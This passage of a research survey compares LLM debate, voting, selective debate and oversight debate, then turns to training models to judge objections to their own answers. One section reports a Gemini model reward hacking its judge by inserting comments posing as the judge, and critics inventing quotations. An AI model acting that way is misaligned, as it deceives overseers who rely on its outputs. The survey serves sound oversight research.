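In the two-option example, the expected belief rises from 0.67 to 0.74 in one round if right answers come with enough confidence to count double, and falls to 0.59 if wrong answers count double instead. The method therefore needs confidence that tracks accuracy, but language models are often confident when wrong. Zhu and colleagues trained the copies to answer correctly, state accurate confidence and use one another's confidence. They did this with reinforcement learning, which adjusts a model to earn higher rewards.

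They also changed the starting answers, using a script to sample ten and keep the most varied five instead of sampling only five. The share of questions with at least one correct starting answer rose from 79.2% to 91.0% for Qwen2.5-7B and from 74.2% to 90.3% for Llama-3.1-8B. For Qwen, the average number of different answers rose only from 1.45 to 1.61. About three-quarters of the added answers must therefore have been right, which is surprisingly high for answers that five ordinary samples tended to miss.

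Variety alone doesn't help copies that only count each other's answers. When the right answer is already the most common, replacing repeated answers with rarer ones moves the copies towards an even split, as forced opposition does. Zhu and colleagues prove that variety helps, but only by assuming that debate succeeds at least as often when it starts with more distinct answers. Their own data support this only weakly, since the correlation between initial variety and the gain from debate was 0.07 for Qwen and 0.02 for Llama, which means variety explained less than 1% of the differences in gain.

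The table shows average accuracy over their six benchmarks, calculated from the published scores.

| Method | Qwen2.5-7B | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|
| One answer | 71.4 | 65.4 |
| Ordinary debate | 70.3 | 66.7 |
| Vote among five | 74.3 | 68.5 |
| Debate with varied starting answers | 74.9 | 69.5 |
| Debate with trained confidence | 75.5 | 70.9 |
| Debate with both | 76.0 | 70.8 |

The combined method beat the vote by 1.7 points for Qwen and 2.4 for Llama. But it used a trained model and far more responses, while the vote used five answers from the untrained model. A vote among the trained model's answers would be a fairer baseline, but the published results don't include one. Copies trained to combine varied answers without stating confidence averaged 74.0% for Qwen and 70.0% for Llama, so training alone doesn't explain the whole result, at least for Qwen.

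### Right answers that the vote misses

A vote can fail even when one of the copies has the right answer. *When Debate Helps* calls the share of such questions "recoverable headroom". Debate can beat the vote by rescuing these minority answers, or by finding a right answer that no copy had at first. It loses ground when it spoils answers that the vote had right:

gain over the vote = *H* × *R* + *M* × *I* − *V* × *L*

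Here *V* is the share of questions the vote gets right, *H* is the headroom, and *M* is the share on which no copy starts with the right answer. Debate corrects a share *R* of *H* and a share *I* of *M*, and it changes a share *L* of *V* from right to wrong. This is the accounting identity for hold and repair rates, with the vote's answer in place of the thesis.

In one test, four copies of the small model Qwen3-4B answered questions from MMLU-Redux, a corrected edition of MMLU. A simple vote was right on 72.33% of questions. On another 11.67%, the vote was wrong but at least one copy had the right answer. Debate corrected 45.7% of these, which added 5.33 percentage points to the score, and it added 0.67 points on questions that no copy had initially answered correctly. It also changed some right answers to wrong ones, which took away 2.00 points. The final score was 76.33%, a net gain of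 4.00 points.

The researchers made these copies differ by adding small random changes to the model's weights, producing hundreds of variants, then chose four whose answers complemented one another. Over five runs on eight sets of questions, teams chosen this way beat ordinary debate by 1.1 to 1.5 points for Qwen and by 1.0 to 2.0 points for OLMo-3-7B, another open-weight model.

In this study, even ordinary debate beat a vote among twenty answers at a matched budget, by 74.8% to 71.6% for Qwen and 60.1% to 58.2% for OLMo. That contradicts the earlier results, but most of Qwen's lead comes from 60 questions about morality, on which debate scored 50% and the vote 30%. Without them, the lead shrinks from 3.2 points to 0.8. When the researchers reran the debate five times with uniform settings, it averaged 67.7% on the same moral questions. Debate's score on these questions varies too much between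 set-ups to be a good reason for preferring it.

The study gives better evidence that the exchange itself improves accuracy. The researchers applied the same final step, a vote with a judge model to break ties, to the starting answers and again after each round, so the judge can't account for the difference. Averaged over four kinds of team and five benchmarks, accuracy rose from 76.45% at the start to 78.52% after three rounds. The later answers took more computation, which this control doesn't correct for.

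Accuracy then stopped rising as the copies converged. All four gave the same answer on 66.5% of questions at the start and on 95.8% after five rounds. Meanwhile, the share of questions on which at least one copy was right fell from 84.0% to 79.3%. Some right answers were therefore lost before the final step, which is a reason to stop after two or three rounds.

According to *When Debate Helps*, neutrality fails because models respond to the quality of the reasoning they read. In the experiment, a copy read either correct or incorrect reasoning of the same length, with every stated answer removed. Correct reasoning raised the odds of the right answer relative to incorrect reasoning, but two equally persuasive arguments for different answers would also produce such a difference. Comparing each kind of reasoning with a neutral message was more informative. Correct reasoning helped more than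 incorrect reasoning harmed, for both models on both sets of questions.

Debate doesn't always improve on the initial vote, even when the right answer is available. On competition maths, OLMo's four teams had headroom of 3.3 to 6.3 points, but all four finished 0.3 to 1.7 points below their initial votes.

### Calling in other copies only when needed

If debate repairs some answers and spoils others, using it selectively could save computation and avoid some of the damage. *Efficient Multi-Agent Reasoning via Confidence-Guided Adaptive Debate* (Yoa, Sim and colleagues, 2026) describes a system called LASE, in which one lead copy answers first. A script checks the probability the model gave each token of that answer and keeps the answer if every probability was high. Otherwise, another copy acts as devil's advocate and the lead copy revises its answer. If the lead remains uncertain, two further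 copies can give hints.

On 500 competition maths problems, Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash scored 80.0% with one answer, 86.4% with a vote among seven answers and 74.8% with ordinary debate. LASE scored 87.2% with an average of 1,100 tokens per problem, compared with 5,200 for the vote and 11,800 for debate. Running LASE five times and voting on the results used 5,400 tokens, close enough to the vote among seven for a fair comparison. It scored 88.0%, which is 1.6 points higher than that vote, or eight more problems.

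Those maths scores may partly reflect formatting. OpenAI's GPT-4.1-mini scored 73.0% when it gave one answer to each of the same 500 problems, but 79.8% on a set that contained only problems from the hardest level. The LASE prompt asks for a plain number, but the answers to many competition problems are expressions, so the scoring may have missed some correct responses.

Fan, Yoon and Ji (2026), in *iMAD*, look for doubt in the text instead. They use a single prompt to have the model explain its answer, argue for a plausible alternative, and then choose between them and state its confidence in each. The objection is compulsory, as in a dialectic pipeline, but here only its strength matters. A strong objection to a weakly argued answer suggests that the answer is unreliable.

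A script extracts 41 features from the response, such as hedging words, contrasts and sentence complexity. From these, a small neural network determines whether to start a full debate with assigned roles, like that of Liang and colleagues. Fan and colleagues didn't rely on the stated confidence alone because wrong answers often had high confidence scores. They trained the network on two sets of questions and tested it on six others, three of which include images. The table shows accuracy for Gemini 2.0 Flash, with the average number of tokens per question, to the nearest hundred, in brackets.

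| Test | One pass | Vote among five | Full debate | iMAD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MedQA (medical exams) | 76.6 (700) | 77.3 (3,500) | 81.9 (4,000) | 82.0 (1,300) |
| MMLU | 86.8 (800) | 88.2 (3,800) | 89.5 (3,300) | 89.2 (1,000) |
| GSM8K | 71.3 (600) | 74.5 (3,600) | 76.4 (3,400) | 84.8 (1,000) |
| OKVQA (images) | 88.3 (1,900) | 89.2 (11,000) | 89.8 (7,800) | 90.3 (2,600) |
| VQA-v2 (images) | 77.5 (2,200) | 77.6 (14,000) | 81.0 (8,800) | 81.3 (3,500) |
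| ScienceQA (images) | 86.0 (1,700) | 86.2 (9,800) | 89.4 (6,800) | 90.8 (2,900) |

iMAD used 57% to 70% fewer tokens than full debate and was at least as accurate on every test except MMLU. The paper's headline figures are a 92% saving and a gain of 13.5 points, but these come from different comparisons. The saving is relative to a more expensive debate among five copies on MedQA, and the gain is relative to a single pass on GSM8K.

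Selective debate can beat debating every question because it turns fewer right answers into wrong ones. On GSM8K, full debate corrected wrong answers on 19.1% of questions but made right answers wrong on 14.0%. iMAD started a debate on only about 22% of questions. It corrected wrong answers on 16.2% of all questions and made right answers wrong on 2.7%, which accounts for the rise in accuracy from 71.3% to 84.8%.

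That starting score is low, however. In the tests by Yoa and colleagues, the same model scored 88.4% in one pass on variations of GSM8K problems. Fan and colleagues limited responses to 512 tokens, so some of the errors may have been unfinished calculations, which a classifier could recognise from the form of the text. Their vote also performed surprisingly poorly. Their default temperature was 0, and if they used it for the vote too, the five answers were probably almost identical, leaving little chance of improving on one pass.

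Neither system helps much when the model is confidently wrong. On MMLU, debate would have corrected the model's answer on 6.9% of the questions, but iMAD started a debate on only about half of these. Fan and colleagues attribute the misses to short factual questions, where wrong answers sound fluent and contain few signs of doubt. Yoa and colleagues found the same kind of failure in LASE and doubt that forcing a debate would fix it, because copies of one model tend to share its blind spots and may endorse the error.

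## Debate before a judge who knows less

When copies of a model share a mistake, a person who sees only their final answer cannot notice it. Oversight debate is meant to help that person decide whether to accept the answer. In experiments, it has helped judges most when the debaters could show them evidence they lacked, and results are mixed when judges already have all the information. A dialectic pipeline resembles a small version of such a debate but lacks two things that oversight debate depends on, a separate judge and a reward for exposing mistakes.

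### A game that liars should lose

*AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposed debate as a way to train models on questions that people can't judge unaided. Two copies of a model read a question and each state an answer. They then take turns making short statements, and a human judge decides which of them gave the most true and useful information. The game is zero-sum. The debaters choose their own answers, which may be the same.

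The proposal depends on the claim that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie". If that is true, a debater who lies will keep losing to one who points out the lie, so training both to win should make both honest. This only works if the debaters are opponents. If the judge rewarded both for seeming honest, they could agree on the same falsehood, and neither would have a reason to expose it.

Suppose the question is where to go on holiday. Alice suggests Alaska and Bob suggests Bali, which is warmer. Alice objects that the judge's passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and Bob replies that an express service takes only two weeks. The judge only has to settle the point about the passport, without comparing beaches or prices. If both debaters choose their best arguments, this exchange is evidence about all the other arguments they could have used.

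Irving and colleagues compare this to classes of problems in complexity theory. A judge who answers questions directly can supervise a model only on problems the judge can solve, which corresponds to the class P. A judge who checks proposed solutions can also supervise it on problems like the SAT puzzles, which corresponds to the class NP. A long debate extends supervision to PSPACE, the class of problems a computer can solve with a moderate amount of memory, however long it takes.

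Counting the prime numbers up to a trillion shows how debate can help a judge who couldn't do the count alone. Alice states the total and the count for the lower half of the range. If her total is wrong, her count for at least one half must be wrong too, and Bob picks a half where it is. She divides that half again, and after about 40 rounds they disagree about a single number, which the judge can test. The judge checks one number and some additions, yet Alice can win only with the correct total. Irving and colleagues stress that this is an analogy. The example assumes debaters with unlimited computing power and a judge who makes no mistakes.

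They also ran a small experiment with images of handwritten digits. The judge, an image classifier, saw only six pixels of each image. When the pixels were chosen at random, it identified 59.4% of the digits. In the debate, an honest player and a liar each committed to a digit and took turns revealing pixels. The honest player won on 88.9% of the images, where a win required defeating all nine possible lies. When the liar didn't have to commit to a digit in advance, the honest player won on 74.4%. Neither player could fake a pixel, so the judge always had some reliable evidence.

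### Four differences from a dialectic pipeline

A dialectic pipeline also has an answer, an objection and a decision, but their roles are different.

| | Dialectic pipeline | Oversight debate |
|---|---|---|
| Who decides | The model that wrote the thesis and antithesis | A separate person or model |
| What the decider knows | As much as the arguers | Less than the arguers, or is less able |
| Reward for winning | None | Each debater learns to win |
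| Goal | A better answer | A trustworthy verdict on someone else's answer |

Irving and colleagues intended debate as a training method. Once the debaters have learned to be honest, a user can take a model's first answer without any debate. A dialectic pipeline instead repeats its argument for every question, without training the model. Irving and colleagues also thought that arguing against one's own position is a good way to think, and that strong models might do so without being trained to. That is a reason to expect better answers, but it gives an outsider no way to check them.

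Most experiments on oversight debate cover only part of the proposal. Researchers prompt existing models to win but don't train them on the judge's decisions. These experiments can measure how well judges do with a debate, but not whether debate makes a model honest.

### When only the debaters can read the text

In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024) used questions about science-fiction stories of roughly 7,000 tokens that the judge could not read. Two copies of GPT-4 Turbo read the story and defended different answers over three rounds, with at most 150 words each per round. The judge saw the question, the two answers and the debate. The debaters could quote the story, and a program showed the judge which quotations matched the text.

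The researchers mainly compared debate with consultancy, in which a single model argues for one answer while the judge asks questions. They assigned the consultant the right answer half the time and the wrong answer otherwise. The table gives the percentage of questions judges answered correctly.

| Help for the judge | Model as judge | Human judge |
|---|---|---|
| None | 48 | 60 |
| One consultant | 54 | 78 |
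| Two debaters | 76 | 88 |

A model that could read the story scored 92.5%, so debate closed about three-fifths of the gap for model judges. Human judges could also tell fairly well when to trust their own verdicts. They were at least 75% confident about roughly two-thirds of the questions, and on those they were right 94% of the time. An overseer could use the judges' confidence to decide which verdicts need another check.

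Khan and colleagues then made the arguments more persuasive, mainly by generating several drafts of each and having a model choose the most convincing. Judges became more accurate as debaters grew more persuasive, but less accurate as consultants, who faced no opponent, did. The extra persuasiveness helped debaters more when they argued for the right answer, and consultants more when they argued for the wrong one.

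The verified quotations were essential because, without them, a debater with the wrong answer could invent a different story and the judge could not find out. The judges' only handicap was the missing text, which a debater could supply by quoting it. A synthesis step has no such gap, because the model has already seen everything it used for the thesis and antithesis.

### When the judge has the same information

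Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024), in *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, tried debate on nine sets of questions, three with an article hidden from the judge and six with no hidden article. The debaters were copies of Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro, and the judges were that model and three weaker ones.

Debate beat consultancy on every kind of question, but this is a weak test because half of the consultants argued for a wrong answer with nobody to contradict them. A harder test is to compare the judge's answers after a debate with its answers alone. When the article was hidden from the judges, three of the four did better with a debate, though they did better still when they could read the article. On text questions with nothing hidden, only GPT-3.5 clearly gained from debate. The result for Gemini 1.0 Pro could have been chance, and Gemma 7B, the weakest judge, did worse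 with a debate.

Gemini 1.5 Pro was also less accurate on these questions when it judged a debate between its own copies than when it answered directly. This is the closest case to a dialectic pipeline with forced opposition, since one model argued for both answers and then decided, with the same information throughout. It differs in that the judge had no first answer of its own to defend and gave its verdict without written reasoning. But the result fits the earlier evidence that a model gains little from being required to object to its own answer.

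An overseer most needs to know how often a judge approves a wrong answer, which average accuracy doesn't show. Kenton and colleagues therefore looked separately at cases where the stronger model argued for the answer it would have chosen. This answer was right on 71% to 88% of questions, depending on the type of question. Judges tended to accept it, right or wrong, when the model had no opponent. Adding an opponent led them to reject many more of the wrong answers, but also a few more of the right ones.

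This resembles the trade-off between the repair rate and the hold rate, but an overseer may weigh the two sides differently from someone who only wants a high score. In training, approving a wrong answer rewards the model for a mistake, while rejecting a right one only withholds a reward.

More recent experiments haven't settled how much debate helps without hidden information. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) had Claude Opus 4.5 debate claims about ten little-known scientific and technological developments. People chose between two statements, read a debate and chose again. Their accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6%. With a consultant, accuracy went from 51.3% to 48.8%, a change that could easily be due to chance.

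Debate seems to have corrected some of the human judges' false beliefs, which is encouraging, but the judges were still far from reliable. The published percentages fit groups of only 92 people for debate and 80 for consultancy. If those were the group sizes, an accuracy of 57.6% is not clearly better than chance.

Model judges in the same study started with much higher scores than the human judges, and their scores moved in both directions. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 rose from 84.9% to 90.4%, while Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85.3% to 78.9%, although the fall could be due to chance. A developer who replaces human judges with a weaker model therefore can't assume that debate will help the model just because it helps people.

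It is also unclear whether debaters arguing for the truth will keep their advantage as models become more persuasive. Khan and colleagues found that the advantage grew with the debaters' skill, but Kenton and colleagues saw no clear trend on questions without a hidden article. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026), models gained less than people did from arguing for true claims instead of false ones. The researchers suggest that this advantage might shrink further as models improve.

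### Arguments with a flaw that nobody can find

A dishonest debater may win even before a judge who makes no mistakes. Suppose Alice claims a very large number is prime when it is the product of two large primes. She divides the smaller numbers into ten ranges and claims that no range contains a factor. Bob can run a quick test that shows the number isn't prime, so he knows that at least one of her claims is false. But finding a factor could take any computer too long. If he challenges a range at random, he will probably pick one that Alice is right about.

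An obfuscated argument contains a flaw that both debaters know is there but neither can locate. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) points out that such arguments have arisen in earlier debate experiments. The 2018 theory avoided the problem only by assuming that the debaters had unlimited computing power.

*Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (2023) described a form of debate that an honest debater can win with limited computation. But the debaters must write out a complete argument that a human could check, so this form of debate loses the main benefit of following a single line of dispute.

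Prover-estimator debate keeps that benefit and relieves Bob of the need to find the flaw:

1. Alice, the prover, divides her claim into smaller claims.
2. Bob, the estimator, gives the probability that each of them is true.
3. Alice picks a claim whose probability she disputes and states whether it is too high or too low.
4. She divides that claim in turn, and the process repeats until a human can judge what remains.

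Alice scores more points the further off Bob's probability was, but only if she correctly said whether it was too high or too low. If she got the direction wrong, she loses points.

In the example with ten ranges, suppose that exactly one of Alice's claims is false. Bob can reject her conclusion without locating the mistake by giving each claim a 90% chance of being true while maintaining that one of the ten must be false. Whichever claim she picks is probably true, so his estimate is off by only 10 percentage points. If she divides that claim into ten more and still can't locate the flaw, his next estimate is off by at most one point. Alice therefore gains almost nothing from a flaw that neither of them can find.

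The disadvantage is that Bob can defeat some correct arguments by doubting every step a little. The guarantee for an honest Alice therefore applies only to stable arguments. Suppose that each smaller claim has at most a probability ε of being wrong. The argument is ρ-stable if, for every ε,

probability that the conclusion changes ≤ ρ × ε

A 100-step proof that fails if any step fails has a ρ of 100, because a 1% chance of error in each step could make the whole proof certain to fail. If two-thirds of studies support a drug, the claim that most do has a ρ of only 4, because a quarter of the supporting studies would have to be wrong before they were no longer a majority.

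Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that an honest prover can win with a stable argument if she can answer every smaller claim in it. They also prove that an honest estimator can stop a dishonest prover from profiting on average, even when the argument is unstable. The method therefore rejects both true and false arguments when it can't distinguish between them.

These theorems are about idealised players, who need a lot of computation. The bound on Bob's computation includes a factor of 2 to the power 3*q*, where *q* is the number of smaller claims at each step. With ten claims, this factor alone is about a billion. A 2026 revision also had to change the definition of stability to repair an error in the main theorem.

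### Why one model in all three parts gives little assurance

*Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) observes that someone deciding whether to accept one model's answer is in the position of the judge in a consultancy. A person who reads the final answer of a dialectic pipeline is in the same position, not that of a debate judge. The model may have raised an objection and answered it, but it also chose the objection and decided how much weight to give it.

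The three passes are likely to share errors. In *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators*, Saunders, Yeh and colleagues (2022) trained one model both to write summaries and to criticise them. They expected the model to be able to detect any mistake as a critic that it could detect as a writer. By the same reasoning, a false claim in the thesis will probably remain in the antithesis and the synthesis. If the three passes then agree, their agreement isn't independent evidence that the answer is right.

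Saunders and colleagues also found signs that models can detect flaws that they leave out of their critiques. If a model raises no good objection, that is therefore weak evidence that none exists.

Carro and colleagues found that similarity among the model judges on a panel can make errors harder to correct. In panels of similar judges, a minority with the right answer gave it up more often than a minority with the wrong answer adopted the right one. The pattern reversed in diverse panels.

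Using one model for both sides doesn't necessarily make a debate fail. Irving and colleagues suggested it so that neither debater would be strong enough to fool the other. In their proposal, the two copies have opposite rewards, so one benefits from exposing the other's mistakes. In a prompted pipeline, the model that writes the antithesis gets no reward for finding a real flaw and no penalty for raising a weak one that it later rejects in the synthesis.

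Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026), in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, show how much this reward matters. They trained a Gemini model on hard maths problems, with a weaker Gemini model deciding which solutions to reward. Without an opponent, the model's accuracy rose at first and then fell, while its reward kept rising. It had learned to persuade the judge, for example by adding comments written as if they came from the judge.

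In the debate version, the same model also acted as a critic. If a solution earned a reward of *r*, its critic earned 1 − *r*. Accuracy reached 74.7%, compared with 72.6% without the critic, and held up much better as training continued. Training with an answer key reached 77.3%, so debate closed a little under half of the gap between training without the critic and training with an answer key.

The critic's reward mattered more than its instructions. One prompt instructed it to confirm correct solutions, and another to make the strongest case against every solution. By the end of training, critics with either prompt behaved the same way and rarely conceded. In preliminary runs, the method did no better with ready-made critics that received no training than with no critic. Those ready-made critics are the closest counterpart to a prompted antithesis.

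But a critic rewarded for winning can win without being right. When the researchers set no limit on length, the critic won almost every time by writing long critiques that impressed the judge. They solved this with a limit of 150 words or fewer, which also left less room to explain subtle errors. When they weakened the judge, the critic often invented quotations from the solution it was attacking. The experiment covered only maths, and the researchers could see what had gone wrong because they had an answer key, which an overseer usually lacks.

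### Objections that a reader can check

A written objection can still help someone who checks it. In experiments by Saunders and colleagues, people found about 50% more flaws in summaries when they could see a model's critiques. The critiques also helped them find 50% more of the flaws that other people had planted to mislead readers. The reviewers could check the critiques against the original passage, so they didn't have to trust the critic.

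McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024), in *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, found a similar benefit for code. They trained models at OpenAI to criticise code that other models had written. On code with naturally occurring errors, evaluators preferred the models' critiques to human ones in 63% of cases, and the models caught more bugs than paid reviewers did. The models also reported bugs that didn't exist. Reviewers who worked with a critic model caught about as many real bugs as the model alone and reported fewer false ones.

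Another model can sometimes do this checking. In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026), a strong model solved programming and logic problems. A second copy of that model decided whether it agreed with the solution and argued for its view, and a weaker model judged whether the solution was right. In the paper's version of consultancy, the first copy defended its own solution without a critic.

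The table shows how many points the critic added to the judge's score. The score averages how well the judge identified right solutions and how well it identified wrong ones, so a judge that approved everything would do badly.

| Strong model | Judge | Problems | Change with a critic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Claude Opus 4.5 | Logic | +15.7 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Gemini 3 Flash | Logic | +14.0 |
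| Qwen3.5-122B | Qwen3.5-35B | Code | +14.0 |
| gpt-oss-120B | gpt-oss-20B | Code | +1.4 |
| Qwen3.5-35B | Qwen3-4B | Code | −0.2 |

In the three successful pairs, the share of wrong solutions the judge approved fell by 7.3 to 10.0 percentage points, and the judge rejected about as many right ones as before. The critic often gave the judge something specific to test, such as an input on which a program failed. Most of the benefit came from the first critique, and removing the later rounds of argument made no measurable difference.

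Elasky and colleagues conclude that a critique helps only when the critic is better than the judge at telling right solutions from wrong ones and the judge checks the critic's claims instead of just summarising them. Neither condition held in either of the two unsuccessful pairs, so the experiment can't separate their effects. The explanation is plausible, but five pairs are too few to establish it.

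A dialectic pipeline does poorly on the first condition because the same model writes and judges the antithesis. A human reader may make better use of the objection. If the purpose is oversight, showing that reader the antithesis probably makes more sense than showing only the synthesis, because they can then check the disputed calculation or look up the disputed passage themselves. They should also know whether the prompt required the model to disagree, since otherwise they may mistake a required objection for a warning.

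## Training a model to oppose itself and judge the objection

In a dialectic pipeline, the model, rather than a person, has to check an objection against the passage or the code. Models that haven't been trained to do this often give up a right answer because of a wrong objection. Abbasloo and Cheng (2026), in *Benchmarks Don't Talk Back*, trained two small models to argue against their own answers and then judge the argument. Afterwards, when a challenger was wrong, the models kept about 89% of their right answers, up from 53% for one model and 25% for the other. But they also rejected many more valid objections. Arguing with itself no longer does a trained model much harm, but it changes accuracy by less than a point.

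### Changing an answer because someone doubts it

In an early experiment, Laban, Murakhovs'ka and colleagues (*Are You Sure?*, 2023) had ten models answer questions from seven sets, then challenged the answers without giving an argument, for example by asking "Are you sure?" The models changed 46% of their answers, and accuracy fell by 17 percentage points on average. The researchers called this the FlipFlop effect.

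Asking "Are you sure?" doesn't indicate whether an answer is right or wrong, so it gives the model no reason to change it. Even so, every model changed its wrong answers more often than its right ones. GPT-4 changed 30.3% of its wrong answers and 10.4% of its right ones, but its accuracy still fell by 6.4 points because most of its first answers were right. Claude 2 changed 69.7% of its wrong answers and 53.4% of its right ones, and its accuracy fell by 24.8 points. The drop also depended on the wording of the challenge. It averaged 7.2 points for "Are you absolutely certain about that?" and 22.9 points for "I don't think so, are you sure?"

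Laban and colleagues then trained Mistral-7B, an open-weight model, on invented conversations. The right response was to change the answer in half of them and to confirm it in the other half. The best version cut the average loss from 9.5 points to 3.8. On the hardest questions and challenges, which were kept out of training, the loss fell from 26.5 points to 12.9. Training on a single set of questions made the loss larger. A model that never changed its answer would show no loss on this test, even though it could not correct its mistakes.

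### Twenty-one models argue against themselves

Abbasloo (2026), in *Evaluating LLM Reasoning Beyond Correctness and CoT*, replaced the bare question with an argument written by the model itself. The method, SIEV, is a dialectic pipeline for testing a model, not for improving its answers. After the model answers, a second prompt tells it to challenge the answer "no matter what", even if it thinks the answer is right. The last prompt presents the objection as another agent's and tells the model to "update your answer".

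All 21 models became less accurate on both GSM8K and MMLU. The table shows the percentage of correct answers before and after the objection for six of them.

| Model | GSM8K | MMLU |
|---|---|---|
| O3 | 97.1 → 93.6 | 92.2 → 90.3 |
| O3-mini | 96.1 → 91.6 | 85.0 → 83.8 |
| GPT-5 | 96.8 → 82.0 | 92.2 → 86.7 |
| GPT-4o | 95.9 → 84.2 | 86.5 → 68.6 |
| GPT-5-chat | 96.4 → 56.2 | 88.2 → 50.5 |
| GPT-3.5 | 76.4 → 40.2 | 67.7 → 35.2 |

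GPT-5-chat answered 96.4% of the GSM8K questions correctly at first and 56.2% at the end, so its hold rate was at most 58%. Abbasloo takes such losses as a sign that the models' reasoning is fragile. The prompts are a simpler explanation for part of the losses. A model told to object to a right answer is likely to write a misleading objection, and "update your answer" suggests that something needs to change.

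Abdali and colleagues had reported no such loss for GPT-4o on GSM8K. The two procedures differ in several ways, but the contrast is further reason to suspect that forced opposition didn't produce Abdali's maths results.

SIEV also gives each model a "dialectic score", which is its final accuracy multiplied by (0.7 + 0.3*d*), where *d* is the share of questions on which the antithesis gave a different answer from the thesis. Rewarding different answers is strange on GSM8K, where o3-mini's thesis was right 96.1% of the time, so a different answer would nearly always have been wrong. O3-mini had the second-highest final accuracy but came seventh on the dialectic score, because its antithesis differed from its thesis on only 29.4% of questions.

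Having another model write the objection helped in many cases. GPT-5's final accuracy on GSM8K rose by 5.4 to 14 points, depending on the other model. But the largest gain brought it to about 96%, slightly below the 96.8% it scored before reading any objection.

### Sorting the cases by who was right

Total accuracy can't show whether a model judged objections badly or received bad ones. Abbasloo and Cheng therefore built a test that records whether the model, the challenger, both or neither had the right answer. The test uses 327 questions and 17 challengers. Fifteen challengers are outside models, from small open-weight ones to OpenAI's GPT-5.6. The other two are a frozen copy of the untrained model and the tested model's own critique. Each tested model answers a question once, and every challenger argues against that same answer.

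The table shows how often each case came up and how often the untrained models then ended on the right answer, all in percent.

| Who was right at first | Qwen3-8B: share | Ended right | Gemma-2 9B: share | Ended right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Only the model | 39.9 | 53.3 | 24.3 | 25.1 |
| Only the challenger | 16.4 | 84.1 | 30.0 | 93.2 |
| Both | 28.3 | 98.7 | 15.8 | 94.8 |
| Neither | 15.4 | 3.5 | 29.9 | 10.1 |

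The figures of 84.1% and 93.2% alone don't show openness to good arguments, because a model that adopted every challenger's answer without reading the argument would score 100% in that row and 0% in the row above it. Gemma's scores are close to this pattern. Abbasloo and Cheng call the behaviour of both models "close to unconditional surrender".

That description is too strong for Qwen. If a model changed its answer at the same rate whether the challenger was right or wrong, its scores in the first two rows would add up to 100. Gemma's add up to 118 and Qwen's to 137, so Qwen distinguished somewhat between good and bad objections. It still gave up nearly half its right answers when the challenger was wrong.

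Three frontier models, without knowing which answer was correct, also read 121 cases in which an untrained model had abandoned a right answer. They judged that the model had given in every time, adopting or restating the challenger's view without any valid pushback.

### When the objection is the model's own

In a dialectic pipeline, the model challenges its own answer. Qwen's accuracy fell from 68.2% on its first answers to 60.5% after it read its own objections, and Gemma's fell from 40.0% to 30.9%. Average accuracy across nine public benchmarks, covering subjects such as maths, code and science, also fell, from 53.3% to 50.0% for Qwen and from 27.0% to 19.9% for Gemma.

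The final prompt here tells the model to update its answer if the objection is "genuinely right" and to defend it otherwise, so these losses don't come from an instruction to change the answer. Abbasloo and Cheng also tried stronger instructions with the full set of challengers. Even when they told Qwen to change its answer only if the challenger proved it wrong beyond doubt, Qwen kept only 59.5% of its correct answers that were wrongly challenged, compared with 53.4% under the normal prompt. A better-worded synthesis prompt is therefore unlikely to solve the problem in models like these.

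### How the training works

The method is called Self-Disagreement, and it uses reinforcement learning on questions with known answers. Abbasloo and Cheng first had the untrained model attempt each of 2,629 questions 32 times. They kept the 476 that it got right in more than 5% but no more than 60% of attempts, so that the model would be wrong often but could still reach the answer. Each exchange then goes through five steps:

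1. The model writes a thesis, with its reasoning.
2. In a separate conversation, the same model reads the question and the thesis and argues against the thesis, even where it appears correct. It doesn't see the reference answer.
3. Back in the original conversation, the model reads the objection and gives a verdict on whether the objection's final answer is correct.
4. It then commits to its own final answer.
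5. A program compares the answers with the reference and computes a reward.

The model makes eight attempts at each question, and training raises the probability of those that earn more than the group's average reward. The objection earns no reward, so training does not directly favor objections that are easy to dismiss.

Let *c*ₜ be 1 if the thesis is right and 0 if it is wrong. Let *c*ₛ be the same for the synthesis and *c*ᵥ for the verdict. The reward is

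*R* = β*c*ₛ + 0.4*c*ᵥ + *c*ₜ − 0.5 × (right thesis abandoned) − 0.5 × (right objection refused)

Each bracket is 1 if the mistake happened and 0 if it didn't. The factor β is normally 1, but 2 if the thesis and antithesis are both wrong, because the model then has to find an answer that neither contains. If the script can't read the thesis or the verdict, the whole reward is −0.75.

In the shop example, the right answer is "4% lower". Suppose the model gives that answer first, then objects that the changes cancel and leave the price the same. If it judges the objection incorrect and keeps its answer, it earns 1 for the thesis, 0.4 for the verdict and 1 for the synthesis, or 2.4 in total. The table compares this with other outcomes.

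| Thesis | Antithesis | Verdict on antithesis | Final answer | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4% lower | The same | Incorrect | 4% lower | 2.4 |
| 4% lower | The same | Correct | The same | 0.5 |
| The same | 4% lower | Correct | 4% lower | 1.4 |
| The same | 4% lower | Incorrect | The same | −0.5 |
| The same | 20% lower | Incorrect | 4% lower | 2.4 |

The model loses 1.9 points of reward for abandoning a right thesis and the same amount for refusing a right objection. Always keeping the thesis or always accepting the objection is therefore not a safe policy, unless one kind of case is much more common than the other. Abbasloo and Cheng also trained a version with a fourfold penalty for refusing a right objection. It accepted more right objections but kept fewer right answers, and the average of the two didn't change. The penalties set how readily the model gives way, but they don't seem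 to improve its judgement.

The model is always instructed to oppose the thesis, but the antithesis it writes often agrees with it. Across 256,000 exchanges in training, when the thesis was already right, the antithesis had the right answer too in 43% of cases.

### Holding more and yielding less

The table shows results in percent, before and after training, over all 17 challengers. The hold and repair rates and the first-answer accuracy are calculated from the published shares.

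| | Qwen3-8B | Gemma-2 9B |
|---|---|---|
| Ended right when only the model was right | 53.3 → 88.9 | 25.1 → 89.5 |
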